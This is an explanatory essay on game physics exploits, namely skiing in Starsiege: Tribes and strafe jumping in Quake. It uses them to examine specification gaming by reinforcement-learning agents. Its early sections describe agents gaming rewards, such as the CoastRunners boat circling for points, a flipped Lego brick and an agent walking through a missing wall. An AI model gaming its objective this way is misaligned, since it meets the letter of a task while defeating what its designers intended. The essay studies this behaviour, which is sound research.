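# Physics glitches in games such as Starsiege: Tribes, and whether they predict how learned agents exploit flaws in their environments

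## What specification gaming is, and what a game glitch has to do with it

Starsiege: Tribes is a multiplayer shooter from 1998. Its players found that they could build up speed by tapping the jump key at the right moments on the way down a hill. They called this skiing and used it to cross the game's huge maps, although nobody had designed the game to work that way. Programs that learn by trial and error find similar unplanned tricks in the simulated worlds where researchers train them. The question is how far the players' history predicts what the programs will do.

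In games, a physics glitch is movement or contact behaviour that the physics code permits but the designers did not plan. An exploit is a repeatable sequence of actions that uses such a glitch to gain an advantage. *Super Mario in the Pernicious Kingdoms* (2024) classifies the glitches used by speedrunners, who compete to finish a game in the shortest time. It traces these glitches to the same root causes as ordinary software bugs, though some causes, such as faulty object boundaries, seem specific to games. AI safety researchers use a different term, specification gaming, for the tricks that learning programs use.

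### Learning from reward

A learned agent is a program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from hand-written rules. The usual training method in games is reinforcement learning. As Sutton and Barto (2018) describe it in *Reinforcement Learning*, the world is in some state at each moment, and the agent picks an action. A transition rule gives the probability of each possible next state, and the agent receives a reward, which is a single number.

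One of the textbook's examples is a robot that collects empty soda cans. Its environment is defined entirely by a few states, actions, probabilities and rewards. The robot's battery is either high or low, and it can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the battery is low, go back and recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. Searching on a low battery leaves the battery low with probability β. With probability 1 − β the battery runs flat, somebody has to rescue the robot, and the reward is −3.

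A policy is the rule, usually a neural network, by which the agent chooses an action from what it observes. The rewards from now until the end of an episode add up to the return, G = R₁ + R₂ + … + R_T. If the task has no natural end, each successive reward is multiplied by another factor of γ, a number slightly below 1, so that the sum stays finite. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return.

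Finding that policy takes exploration, which means trying actions that the agent does not yet expect to be best. Sutton and Barto show why with 2,000 randomly generated problems, each a choice among ten options with unknown average payoffs. A learner that always took the option with the best record so far found the truly best one in only about a third of the problems. (Textbooks call sticking with the best-known action "exploitation", which has nothing to do with exploits in the players' sense.)

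A video game fits this scheme closely. The state is whatever the game holds in memory, such as positions, speeds, ammunition and the clock. The actions are button presses, and the transition rule is the game's own code, including its physics, run one frame at a time. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026), which tests language-model agents on speedrunning, describes games this way, with a fixed start and one controller input per frame, so a list of inputs fully determines a run. Researchers have to supply only the reward, and they often use the game's score.

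The designer's intention can enter the scheme only through the reward, and Sutton and Barto warn that the reward may fail to convey it. A chess agent rewarded for taking pieces, for example, may find a way to take them even if it loses the game.

### The definition

Specification gaming is behaviour that satisfies the literal objective without achieving the outcome its designer intended. Researchers still use this definition, which comes from *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020). *Specification gaming* opens with the example of a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red brick's bottom face, and the agent collected it by turning the brick upside down.

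"Specification" is used broadly here to include the reward, any auxiliary rewards and the choice of training environment. A simulated robot that exploits a simulator bug to hook its legs together and slide along the ground is therefore also gaming its specification. On this view, the bug matters less than the false assumption about the simulated physics that the designer made, probably without noticing, and that the task depended on. Krakovna and colleagues add that a traffic-routing system could go wrong in the same way if its designers assumed that the routing software had no security holes.

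"Reward hacking" is a near synonym for specification gaming, though usage varies. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) associates reward hacking with what models learn during training, and studies specification gaming in trained models as they perform tasks.

### A bad reward or a leaky world

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about surprising AI behaviour, sorts its cases of specification gaming into reward misspecification and environment flaws. In reward misspecification, the environment works as designed but the reward favours the wrong behaviour. An environment flaw is a gap or bug in the simulated world that lets an agent reach a properly stated objective by an unintended route. A misspecified reward needs rewriting, while a flawed environment needs a bug fix or an extra constraint.

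The standard example of reward misspecification comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). Most people think the aim of CoastRunners, a boat-racing game, is to finish quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI trained an agent on the score, assuming that it would reflect the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to hit them just as they reappeared. It caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way round the track, yet it averaged a score 20 percent above that of human players without any malfunction in the game.

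Researchers often train on such a reward because agents reach the real goal too rarely to learn from it. Winning NetHack, a dungeon game from 1987, means fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and carrying it back to the surface. A reward for that alone gives an agent no feedback to learn from, so researchers use the score instead. Dharna and colleagues report that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition stayed on the early levels and killed monsters. Reward shaping, which adds intermediate rewards to guide an agent towards a goal it would rarely reach by chance, carries the same risk.

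One form of shaping is safe in a precise sense. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) restates a 1999 result by Ng and colleagues: give every state s a number φ(s), pay a bonus F = γφ(s′) − φ(s) for each move from s to s′, and the best policy stays what it was. The reason is easiest to see with γ = 1. The bonuses along any path then add up to φ at the end minus φ at the start, so a loop that ends where it began earns exactly nothing. A boat that collected bonuses of this kind for getting nearer the finish would lose on one half of the lagoon circle whatever it had gained on the other. Targets that reappear pay again on every lap. (Krakovna and colleagues describe the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward, but in OpenAI's own account the target score was the reward, with nothing on top for the race.)

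*Augmenting Automated Game Testing with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives a clear example of a flaw in the environment rather than in the reward. In one test level, a wall lacked its collision mesh, the invisible surface that stops a character, and the agent quickly learned to walk through the wall to reach its reward. Agents are good at finding such flaws partly because, unlike human testers, they start with no idea of how people are meant to play.

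The two faults call for different diagnoses, and the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists them separately in its debugging advice. For reward hacking, it recommends looking for a loophole in the reward. If a policy seems to do the impossible, it recommends testing whether a hand-scripted policy can reproduce the behaviour.

Still, the line between a fault in the reward and a fault in the environment is blurry, as Dharna and colleagues acknowledge. The CoastRunners agent is the textbook example of a bad reward, but its behaviour also depended on the map. It probably would not have gone round in circles if there had been no lagoon or the targets had been elsewhere. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment, the researchers stopped one trick by changing the reward and the environment together, so the fix is weak evidence of which one was at fault.

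Physics glitches are mostly flaws in the environment rather than in the objective. In the most popular mode of Tribes, a team scores by carrying the enemy's flag home, and skiing doesn't change that objective. The designers didn't foresee that, under the game's transition rule, a well-timed jump on a downhill slope would make a player faster. The same is true of a racing game in which the aim is the fastest lap and the physics code allows a line that no real car could take. Skiing is therefore more like the missing wall than the CoastRunners boat.

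### When an exploit counts as specification gaming

An exploit can use an environment flaw without being specification gaming. The 2020 definition breaks down into three tests:

1. There is a stated objective.
2. There is an intention that the specification fails to capture.
3. The behaviour meets the objective and goes against the intention.

A learned agent's stated objective is easy to find because somebody wrote the reward in code. A player's objective is harder to identify, since a game defines winning but people can want something else from it. *Players' Perception of Bugs and Glitches in Video Games* (2025) quotes a description of speedrunners as players who "redefine the goals of the game for their own purposes". Speedrunners aim for the fastest time under rules that their community sets for categories such as "any%" and "no-glitches". A no-glitches category is in effect a corrected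 specification, because runners added a constraint to exclude unwanted tricks that timing alone did not rule out. Competitive games are simpler, since players and designers at least agree on what counts as a win.

Game glitches are hard to classify as specification gaming mainly because it is hard to say what the designers intended. When an agent exploits an environment flaw, the objective is fine, so the unmet intention has to concern the route (go round the wall, don't walk through it). Someone on a research project can usually say what the intention was. Game designers want several things at once, including a certain way of moving and an entertaining contest, and a glitch can spoil one while serving another. Skiing in 1998 clearly relied on physics that nobody had planned, but Dynamix, the studio behind Tribes, made it an official feature of the sequel. Whether the original skiing was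 also specification gaming depends on which of the designers' intentions we judge it against.

The third test rules out plain failure to learn. *Q-Learning Lab* (2026), a teaching tool, demonstrates this with an agent on a grid that contains pits. Its makers set the reward for falling into a pit at +20, above the threshold of about 7.8 at which a pit becomes the better choice. The optimal policy is then to walk into the nearest pit, and the learning agent did so in all ten runs. In a companion setup the behaviour looked identical, but the pit was not the best choice under the reward as written, so the agent was failing at its objective rather than gaming it. The tool's makers at first mistook that case for reward hacking. To tell the two cases apart, they had to compute the optimal policy and compare the agent's behaviour with it.

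None of this sharply separates gaming a specification from solving a task brilliantly. Krakovna and colleagues put the flipped Lego brick on the same spectrum as Move 37, the move by DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo that astonished experts in 2016, and they know of no objective way to separate the two. *Speedrun ruiner research idea*, an informal post, proposes software that detects and blocks glitches in any game, as an analogue of making rewards and environments robust. The software would gain points for each glitch it blocked and lose points for blocking play that was merely very clever, but the post acknowledges that this distinction is hard to formalise.

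### Four things that "predicts" could mean

The idea that players' exploits predict what learned agents do contains at least four claims, and evidence for one may not support another.

1. Agents will find exploits.
2. Agents will find the same exploits as players.
3. The exploits will take over the agents' behaviour, as skiing took over Tribes.
4. New exploits will follow patches.

The first claim has some theory behind it, at least for rewards. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse et al., 2022) calls a stand-in reward hackable if some change of policy can raise it while lowering the true reward. When the agent may choose among all stochastic policies, which can pick actions at random, every stand-in is hackable unless one of the two rewards is constant or both rank all policies identically. With a finite set of policies, there are always non-trivial pairs of rewards that are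 unhackable. The theorem compares two rewards in a fixed world, so it does not deal directly with faulty physics. It also shows only that a gap between the rewards exists, and an agent still has to find it. Fujinuma and colleagues, for example, mention a glitch in Super Mario Brothers that a speedrunner discovered 40 years after the game's release.

The claim that agents will find the same exploits as players is much stronger, because the results of a search depend on its starting point. Fujinuma and colleagues gave seven agents a slow but working route through a level and let them edit it repeatedly. All seven finished with times within 12 percent of the original. Of six models that started without a route, five ended up 3.8 to 4.9 times faster than the same models had when starting from the slow one. Speedrunners share their discoveries, so each player starts from other people's routes.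 A player community and an agent could therefore search the same physics for years and find different exploits.

Whether a trick takes over is a separate question from whether it is discovered. Suppose a trick saves two seconds when it works and loses twenty when it fails. An agent maximising expected return should use it every time if it lands the trick more than ten times in eleven and has no better option. Below that rate, it should avoid the trick. Players can also agree to ban a trick, or avoid it because it makes the game dull, but an agent has no such reason to hold back unless somebody puts one into the reward.

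A patch is a change to the game, simulator or reward meant to remove an exploit. The claim about patches assumes that closing one route leaves the others open, and that better search finds routes that weaker search missed. Krakovna and colleagues make the second point, noting that a very good algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution where a poorer one stays closer to what the designer wanted. The claim is hard to test against the player record, though, because game developers do not always want to remove an exploit. Fujinuma and colleagues note that some have patched speedrunners' discoveries and others have deliberately preserved them. When a studio keeps a glitch, as Dynamix did with skiing, we can't observe what players would have found if it had been removed.

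## Skiing in Starsiege: Tribes

Dynamix, a studio in Eugene, Oregon, released Starsiege: Tribes in December 1998. Most shooters of the time kept players in corridors and rooms, but Tribes put teams on miles of open hills and gave every player a jetpack. It had no single-player campaign beyond a few training missions. When GameSpot reviewed the game in January 1999, about 200 servers were online, and at least three-quarters were running capture the flag, in which teams score by carrying the enemy's flag home.

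The teams' bases are far apart, so players need a quick way to cross the map. Lead designer Scott Youngblood had the idea for the jetpack after watching a rocket-jumping champion at a Quake tournament. It holds enough energy for one big leap. For longer trips, Dynamix supplied vehicles. SUPERJUMP's *Tribes*, a history of the series, lists a one-seat flying bike and two transport aircraft. Players choose light, medium or heavy armour, and those in heavy armour often relied on the transports because they could move no faster than walking pace.

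### How skiing works

A player who runs down a hill in Tribes gains little speed because of friction with the ground. Skiing avoids most of that friction. The player jets over the crest of a hill, cuts the jetpack and taps the jump key rapidly all the way down the far side. The character makes tiny hops and hardly touches the slope, so gravity keeps adding speed. Where the ground starts to rise again, the player fires the jetpack to carry that speed over the next hill, then resumes tapping on the way down.

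In the Eurogamer interview *Tribes And Tribulations*, Chris Mahnken, the producer of the third Tribes game, explained why the tapping works. The interview predates that game's release in October 2004. Early in the first game's beta, a player who landed from a jump stopped dead. The developers thought this felt wrong, so they made friction rise from zero to full strength over a short time after each landing, which let players skid to a halt. If the player jumps again, friction starts from zero at the next landing. If friction rises steadily, for example, a player who jumps after a tenth of that time meets at most 10 percent of full friction, and 5 percent on average.

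The Ringer (2018) describes the bug a little differently, saying that the jump key cancels the collision between the player and the ground. The effect for the player is much the same. The original source code would show how the bug worked, but the publisher, Sierra, seems to have lost it. When asked to open the code, Sierra replied that it had no idea where the code was, according to Sickmon's exchange with other members of the Bugtraq security mailing list.

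A simplified example, with illustrative numbers rather than the engine's constants, shows how much speed a hill can add. On a frictionless slope of angle θ, gravity g accelerates the player down the slope at g sin θ. With g = 10 m/s² and θ = 30°, the acceleration is 10 × 0.5 = 5 m/s². A player who enters the slope at 10 m/s reaches 10 + 5 × 4 = 30 m/s, or 108 km/h, after four seconds, having travelled 80 metres along the slope and dropped 40 metres.

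With friction, the gain per second falls to g(sin θ − μ cos θ), where μ is the coefficient of friction. At μ = 0.3, the player would reach only about 20 m/s in the same four seconds. Above about μ = 0.58, the player would slow down.

The hill can't provide lasting speed by itself, though. A player who slid up an equal hill on the far side would lose all the speed gained on the descent and reach the top at 10 m/s again. The jetpack makes lasting gains possible by supplying the energy for the climb. Suppose it lifts the player over each 40-metre rise with no loss of speed, and every downslope is like the first. The player then leaves successive slopes at 30, 41 and 50 m/s. In this idealised model the player keeps gaining speed, but the gains shrink because a faster player spends less time on each slope.

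In real play, jetpack energy is limited, so a skier has to use just enough to reach the next hill. The Tribes Wiki explains that the skier also has to land on a slope, because a slope turns falling speed into forward speed. In the simple model, a player who falls straight down at 20 m/s onto level ground has no forward speed after landing, while a player who lands on the 30-degree slope would move down it at 10 m/s.

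The tapping was hard on players' hands, and Mahnken recalled that people broke a lot of keyboards. He said players then wrote scripts that jumped repeatedly while they held a key. According to the Tribes Wiki, these scripts sent the jump command hundreds of times a second. PC Gamer's *Great moments in PC gaming* describes an autojump script as something players had to download alongside the game. A learned agent wouldn't need a script, since it could press jump on any frame, but it would still have to learn which hills to use.

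### Who found it

The most detailed account comes from Youngblood, in *The history of Tribes, the fastest shooter in the west* (Lane, 2024). By his account, programmer David Moore was refining the player physics in 1997 when he came to Youngblood's office to say that he had found a bug and wasn't sure what to do with it. Moore had him jet over a hilltop in the game and keep tapping the spacebar on the way down. Youngblood, a keen skier who had recently made a skiing game for Dynamix, told Moore not to fix the bug because it was going to change how he designed maps from then on. Youngblood had told The Ringer much the same story six years before Lane's article, placing it about halfway through development.

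Other accounts credit players. According to the Tribes Wiki, players learned the trick during the beta, and many people believed they were cheating. Richardson, in *The secret game modes YOU invented*, credits "a beta player", and Giant Bomb's *Starsiege* also places the discovery in beta testing. According to GamesRadar+'s *Tribes*, a 2011 preview of a later sequel, players found the exploit and the developers then decided to design it into the next game. ModDB's *Starsiege* credits developers and beta testers together and dates the discovery to shortly before launch. The latest date comes from *Tribes*, a thread on the Straight Dope message board, where a veteran remembered enjoying the game for about a year before anyone discovered and popularised skiing.

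Mahnken's account conflicts most directly with Youngblood's. Mahnken said that skiing was impossible early in the beta, and that players figured out how to ski after the developers reduced the friction on landing.

Youngblood is the best witness to who saw skiing first. He was there, his two tellings agree, and his dates fit the rest of the record. The jetpacks came out of the Quake tournament at the E3 trade show in 1997, and Moore's demonstration used a jetpack, so it must have come later. The Ringer puts the whole development at about two and a half years, which makes the halfway point roughly the autumn of 1997. Dynamix didn't announce the game until May 1998, and outside testers probably didn't get it much before then. Still, both tellings rest on one man's memory, 20 years or more after the event, and he has a reason to favor a good story about his own game.

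The accounts that credit players are weaker evidence of who came first, since none of them names the player. Mahnken, who had also worked on Tribes 2, didn't explain how he knew what had happened in the first game's beta. But players probably did discover skiing, even if Moore had found it first. Dynamix could have known about it since 1997 without telling anyone outside the company, and a beta player who tapped jump on a steep hill would then have found it independently. The suspicions of cheating make sense if nobody had announced the trick. The veteran's year may just be how long skiing took to reach the servers where that person played.

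Even the friction change could fit both accounts if Mahnken used "beta" loosely to mean an internal build, because Moore was the programmer working on collisions and movement. If the developers made that change after outside testing began, either Mahnken or Youngblood is wrong.

Which account is right affects whether we can call skiing an unintended exploit. In every account the physics was an accident, so skiing began as a glitch. If Youngblood is right, however, the lead designer had seen skiing, approved it and built maps for it before the game went on sale. In that case, a player who skied to the enemy flag in 1999 was not going against the designer's wishes, and so was not gaming the specification.

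If beta players were the first to find skiing, it was an unintended exploit until Dynamix chose to leave it in. If it surfaced a year after release, Dynamix had designed the entire game without it, which would make it a very clear case of an unintended exploit.

Dynamix probably kept skiing on purpose without foreseeing how much of the rest of the game it would displace. GameSpot's *Tribes 2 Preview*, written while the sequel was in development, notes that skiing had given heavy armour much more mobility than the designers intended. Dynamix also shipped vehicles that skiing made nearly pointless, and it left players to press the jump key repeatedly instead of giving them a ski button.

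### What skiing did to the game

The team changed the maps first. According to The Ringer, Youngblood designed the remaining ones with skiing in mind, including a large open-air map called Roller Coaster. Lane also reports that the discovery led the team to build the maps around terrain. ModDB instead attributes the fit between the maps and skiing to pure coincidence. That may be partly true of the earliest maps, since Moore could hardly have found the bug without a hill to slide down, but Youngblood's own account is better evidence for the later ones.

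On this terrain players worked out and practised routes, which are sequences of slopes and jetpack bursts that end at the enemy flag. A good route lets the skier arrive at full speed, grab the flag and leave before the defenders can aim. PC Gamer's *A new Tribes game is coming next year* compares the skier to a bird of prey swooping down. Players also fired the game's explosive disc launcher at the ground behind them while skiing, so that the blast pushed them forward.

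The speed of skiing made much of the original design obsolete. The veteran on the Straight Dope board estimated that three-quarters of the game's content was lost. In this player's view, the first Tribes was supposed to be about holding territory, using sensors and combining different kinds of forces, none of which works when people are "essentially untouchable 95% of the time". The figures are a disgruntled player's guesses, but other accounts agree at least about the vehicles, which ModDB calls essentially useless once players could ski and The Ringer calls all but irrelevant.

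Heavy armour was slow, which was a good reason to have transports, but skiing largely removed that reason. NFS4, a poster in the AnandTech forum thread *How do you "Ski" in Tribes?*, had played for quite some time without learning to ski, and was jealous of players in heavy armour who moved as fast as those in light armour. Transports still appealed to players because passengers could fire in flight, which skiing couldn't replace. SUPERJUMP fondly recalls circling an enemy base with a full load of mortars.

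Giant Bomb reports that some players at first decried skiing as cheapening the game, but that the player base later accepted it and relied on it in competition. They may have had little choice, since by PC Gamer's recollection players eventually had to ski to survive.

### Skiing in the sequels

Dynamix made skiing an official feature in Tribes 2 (2001). Players now only had to hold down the spacebar to ski. Many maps had large rounded hills that suited skiing, and a training mission taught the technique.

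The studio also tried to limit the side effects. GameSpot's preview describes steeper terrain that only light armour could cross quickly, and a physics engine that now included air resistance, which slowed medium and heavy armour. Air resistance grows with speed, so it sets a top speed on a given slope, unlike in the frictionless example above. Slowing the heavier armour restored some of the difference between the classes. Dynamix wanted to keep the exploit but change who gained most from it, so these changes weren't a patch in the strict sense.

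Dynamix also redesigned the vehicles, and may have overcorrected. Gamer.nl's *Interview met de mannen achter Tribes Vengeance* quotes Mahnken as telling IGN that the Tribes 2 vehicles were extremely powerful and "basically took over battlefields".

Players disagreed about the new feel. Michael Johnston, whose team had won a major Tribes tournament in 2000, told Lane that Tribes 2 felt "slow and muddy" because of its physics and graphics. He made a mod (a player-made modification) that changed the physics settings and the artwork. The mod helped him get a job on the next game, Tribes: Vengeance, which Irrational Games released in 2004.

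In Vengeance, players no longer had to jump to ski. Holding the spacebar puts the player's armour into a skiing mode that makes it frictionless. Irrational had licensed the engine of Unreal Tournament 2003, and by Mahnken's estimate players in the Unreal games move at about 50 to 70 km/h. Speeds of 250 or 300 km/h were not uncommon in Tribes, and the engine couldn't handle collisions between players and terrain at those speeds. Irrational therefore replaced the engine's movement physics with its own code to support skiing, which had begun as a bug in the original game. The artists also put slopes inside the bases so that skiers could keep some momentum indoors.

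The developers changed the controls for skiing in Tribes 2 and the mechanism in Vengeance, so Richardson's claim that the trick stayed untouched for the entire series is true only of the basic idea.

Hi-Rez Studios kept skiing in Tribes: Ascend (2012). GamesRadar+ describes hills spaced so that a skier who jets off one hilltop can land on the next downslope. On 1 April 2012, less than two weeks before release, Hi-Rez announced as an April Fools' joke that it had finally found and removed the "skiing bug". The press release said the developers could now move on to features such as Super-Slow Walk and Crawl, but MMOHuts' *Tribes* (2012) reported the removal as news. Skiing stayed in the game, and Steam's *Tribes*, the store page for Ascend, lists it first among the key features. The series has kept skiing since, and Epic Games Store's *TRIBES 3* advertises skiing and jetpacks for Tribes 3: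 Rivals, which went into early access in 2024.

### Learning to ski

Skiing remained hard for newcomers even after it became a feature. Mahnken had watched experts at other shooters try Tribes for the first time and found that they were "really not good at all". Their habits were wrong for Tribes, where "simply running somewhere is a mistake", according to PC Gamer's *The surprising return of Tribes*.

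Skiing still took skill once players could do it by holding down a key. Mahnken said that players of Vengeance could reach 125 or 150 km/h fairly easily, but that sustaining 200 km/h was difficult and only very expert players might manage 250 km/h all the time. All of them had the same frictionless armour, so the difference came from how they used the terrain and the jetpack. More than a decade after Tribes 2 had made the tapping unnecessary, one newcomer to Ascend complained on the Straight Dope board of being terrible at the game, especially at skiing. The player did better after switching to a class that could place a turret near the flag and make repairs.

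The gap between beginners and experts was also wider than in rival games. Jon Chey, a cofounder of Irrational, told Lane that he could imagine a beginner killing an expert with a lucky shot in Counter-Strike, but not in Tribes. The Ringer suggests that the learning curve probably hurt sales. Tribes sold fewer than 99,000 copies in 1999, while Half-Life sold more than 445,000. How much skiing contributed to this is hard to tell, because Tribes was an online game when only about a quarter of American households had internet access, and Dynamix had left out copy protection so that people would pirate it.

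Hi-Rez tried to narrow the gap in Ascend by changing the weapons. The classic Tribes guns fire slow projectiles, so a player must predict where a skier will be when the shot arrives. Mick Larkins, who was in charge of the studio's gameplay, told Lane that many players found this far too challenging. Hi-Rez therefore added more guns whose shots hit instantly. The Straight Dope veteran, who had resented skiing since the first game, thought these guns made Ascend the first Tribes to be "somewhat playable despite the skiing".

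## Strafe jumping in Quake, by players and by trained agents

Quake is a series of shooters by id Software that began in 1996. Its players found that they could exceed the game's top running speed by jumping repeatedly while pressing a sideways key and turning the view. This became known as strafe jumping, because shooter players call sideways movement strafing. Like skiing in Tribes, it began as an accident in the physics code and became a basic skill.

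Strafe jumping is better documented than skiing. In 2005 id Software published the source code of Quake III Arena (1999), so we can see which lines cause the trick. John Carmack, the studio's lead programmer, wrote about it publicly while trying to remove it. Programmers have since trained agents on the same kind of movement, so we can compare players and agents on a single trick.

### How the code lets players past the speed limit

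By default, a player in Quake III runs at 320 units per second. Giant Bomb reports that a proper strafe jump can raise this to over 600. Two short routines, one for friction and one for acceleration, make this possible. Both are in *bg_pmove.c*, Debian's copy of the movement code from ioquake3, the volunteer-maintained version of the game.

Ground friction acts only while the player is standing on something. Above a speed of 100, it removes a fixed share of the player's speed each frame, equal to 6 times the length of the frame in seconds. OpenArena Wiki's *Game physics* gives a frame length of 8 milliseconds for 125 frames per second, so at that setting friction removes 6 × 0.008 = 4.8 percent per frame. A player running straight ahead at 320 drops to 304.6, and the acceleration routine immediately adds back the missing 15.4. A player who lands at 400 and keeps running is down to 320 after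 five frames, or 0.04 seconds.

Jumping avoids this loss because, in each frame, the code checks for a jump before it applies ground friction. A player who is pressing jump on landing takes off again without slowing down, but has to release the key after each jump and press it again before touching the ground.

Avoiding friction only preserves speed, though. The extra speed comes from the acceleration routine, which starts from the direction the player is pressing. That direction depends on both the keys and the view, so someone who holds forward and right together is pressing 45 degrees to the right of wherever they are looking. The routine then does three things:

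1. It measures how fast the player is already moving in the pressed direction. For a player with speed v, at an angle θ to that direction, this is v cos θ.
2. It subtracts the result from 320. If nothing is left, it adds no speed.
3. Otherwise it adds speed in the pressed direction, up to the amount left over, but never more than a × t × 320. Here t is the length of the frame, and a is 10 on the ground and 1 in the air.

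The flaw is in the first step, which applies the limit of 320 only to the part of the velocity along the pressed direction. The limit works when a player presses straight ahead, because that part is then the player's whole speed. Pressing at an angle makes that part smaller, so the routine can add speed even when the player is already moving at 320.

Suppose a player is in the air at 400, already well over the limit. The most that one frame can add is 1 × 0.008 × 320 = 2.56. A push adds more to the player's speed the closer it is to the direction of travel, so the best angle is the smallest one that still earns the full 2.56. That happens when v cos θ = 320 − 2.56 = 317.44, which gives cos θ = 0.7936 and an angle of about 37.5 degrees. The new speed is

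√(400² + 2.56² + 2 × 2.56 × 317.44) ≈ 402.0.

This assumes that the player has let go of the jump key, because holding it in the air lowers the 320. The two units are gained in a single frame, and there are 125 frames in a second. With perfect steering, the square of the speed grows by about 1,632 in every frame, so a player goes from 320 to 600 in 158 frames, or less than 1.3 seconds in the air. Human players take longer because their steering isn't perfect.

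At a speed of 400, a player gains speed whenever the pressed direction is between about 37 and 90 degrees from the direction of travel, although the gain is tiny near 90. A player can exceed the limit without turning the view at all. Someone who runs straight at 320, jumps, and then holds forward and right will reach 392 after 37 frames, or 0.3 seconds. By then the speed along the pressed direction has reached 320, and the gains stop until the player turns, so strafe jumpers keep turning during a jump. To travel in a roughly straight line, they switch to the other side from time to time.

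*What is Strafe Jumping?*, by Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin, is the main academic study of the trick. It correctly traces strafe jumping to the acceleration routine but wrongly describes it as a bug in the calculation of ground friction. The friction code works normally. Ground friction doesn't apply to a player in the air, and without the acceleration routine a jumper would never exceed a speed of 320.

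### The same routine in the first Quake

The first Quake already had very similar code, which produced three tricks that Matt's Ramblings explains in the video *The code behind Quake's movement tricks explained*. Players discovered zigzagging early on. They ran forward while rapidly alternating the left and right keys. Each switch created a new angle between the pressed direction and their direction of travel, and they gained speed until friction cancelled the gains. Wall running came next. When a player strafes into a wall while running along it, the wall keeps the player's velocity parallel to it. The velocity therefore can't turn towards the pressed direction, and the angle between them stays at a value that adds speed. The last trick was bunny hopping, in which players chain strafe jumps together.

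Players didn't need to understand any of this to use it. In Speed Demos Archive's *Step aside*, speedrunners had measured zigzagging speeds of up to 450, but why it worked was "a mystery" to them. They guessed that it had something to do with friction, then called it a bug and jokingly corrected that to "a feature". A learned agent can likewise find a sequence of actions that makes it faster without an explanation of why it works.

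Gaining speed in the air takes much more precision in the first Quake than in Quake III. The game compares the speed along the pressed direction with a limit of 30, not 320, so fast players have to press almost exactly sideways to their motion. For QuakeWorld, id's online version of the game, QWiki's *QW physics air* gives the best angle as essentially 90 degrees, at which each frame turns a speed of v into √(v² + 30²). A player at 400 gains 1.1 in a frame. Going from 320 to 600 takes 286 frames at the best angle, or 3.7 seconds at 77 frames per second, about three times as long as in Quake III. At 400, only angles between roughly 86 and 93 degrees add any speed.

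In the original game, unlike in QuakeWorld, the player spends exactly one frame on the ground between jumps, and friction during that frame adds a difficulty. Matt's Ramblings explains that the best speedrunners tap the forward key just before they land, because the best angle on the ground is smaller than in the air.

How much speed a player can gain from strafe jumping also depends on the controls. In tool-assisted speedruns, people script the inputs in advance to avoid the limits of human hands. Their scripts use joystick-style input, which can point in any direction, and pick the best angle in every frame. They can also switch sides from one frame to the next, so the character travels in a nearly straight line with a steady view. One such run completed the game in 9 minutes and 35 seconds, more than two minutes faster than the human record. An agent with equally fine controls could learn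 a form of strafe jumping that no human player can perform.

### Rocket jumping

Another famous technique among Quake players is to jump and fire a rocket at the floor. The blast throws them much higher or farther than an ordinary jump but takes away some of their health. Shooters from 1993 and 1994 already allowed versions of this, but Quake made it popular, and id deliberately kept it in the later games.

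Rocket jumping has a different cause from strafe jumping. The designers wanted explosions to push people, and in Quake III they wrote a rule that briefly suspends ground friction after a player is knocked back, so that the push has a visible effect. Each rule works as intended, but players combined them in a way that nobody had planned. Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin center their account on this contrast. They regard rocket jumping as an unexpected product of rules that somebody wrote, and strafe jumping as an accident in the engine underneath those rules.

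The distinction between strafe jumping and rocket jumping is not perfectly clear, since somebody wrote the acceleration routine too, but it matters to anyone who wants to remove either trick. A programmer can stop strafe jumping by correcting one calculation, whereas rocket jumping involves no mistake, so stopping it means removing or weakening a rule that the designers wanted. A learned agent would have no reason to treat the two differently, because both increase its speed.

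### Carmack's attempt to remove it

Carmack had learned in 1998 how strongly players felt about movement. An id programmer nicknamed Zoid had rewritten Quake II's movement code in a patch, partly to give players more control in the air. The change was controversial enough that Carmack posted an explanation. He defended Zoid's right to make it but conceded that changing the air movement had been a bad idea, because "subtle physics changes can have lots of unintended effects". The next day id let each server choose whether to use the change.

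On 3 June 1999, about six months before the release of Quake III, Carmack tried to curb strafe jumping. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Old News* recounts that he announced a forced quarter-second delay between jumps, then withdrew it a few hours later. He still disliked the trick, calling it "an exploitable bug" and writing that people's hard work practising it didn't justify its existence. To him, the characters were supposed to be action heroes with big guns, and he couldn't picture Arnold Schwarzenegger or Sigourney Weaver "hopping like a bunny rabbit" down a hallway. He also had more fun online when people ran and dodged.

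The released code contains the remains of two fixes. One is the delay. After a hard landing the game still starts a 250-millisecond timer, next to the comment "don't allow another jump for a little while", but the jump routine never checks it. The other is a disabled second version of the acceleration routine, with the comment "proper way (avoids strafe jump maxspeed bug), but feels bad".

This second version pushes the player's velocity straight towards a target velocity of 320 in the direction the player is pressing. The result always lies on the line between the two velocities, so a player already above 320 can only slow down. In the worked frame, the player's speed would drop from 400 to about 398.5 instead of rising to 402.

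Carmack wrote that when he fixed the code so that strafe jumping didn't work, it changed normal running "in an unfortunate way". Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin connect this remark with the disabled routine, and they are probably right, since a delay between jumps would hardly affect running. Carmack didn't explain what felt wrong, but one possibility is that characters felt slower to respond to turns. When a player running at 320 makes a right-angle turn, the normal routine adds 25.6 units of speed in the new direction in the first frame. The corrected routine adds only 18.5, because it uses part of the same push to cancel the old movement.

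Lederle-Ensign and Wardrip-Fruin conclude that strafe jumping survived in large part because the community argued for it. Carmack's post supports a narrower claim. He wrote that "reasonable messages" had convinced him that an immediate jump after landing might be important, which is an argument against the delay. The reason he gave for not correcting the acceleration was the feel of running. So the players may have saved the quick second jump, while the extra speed survived mainly because Carmack disliked the side effects of removing it, though he might have looked harder for a better fix if nobody had cared.

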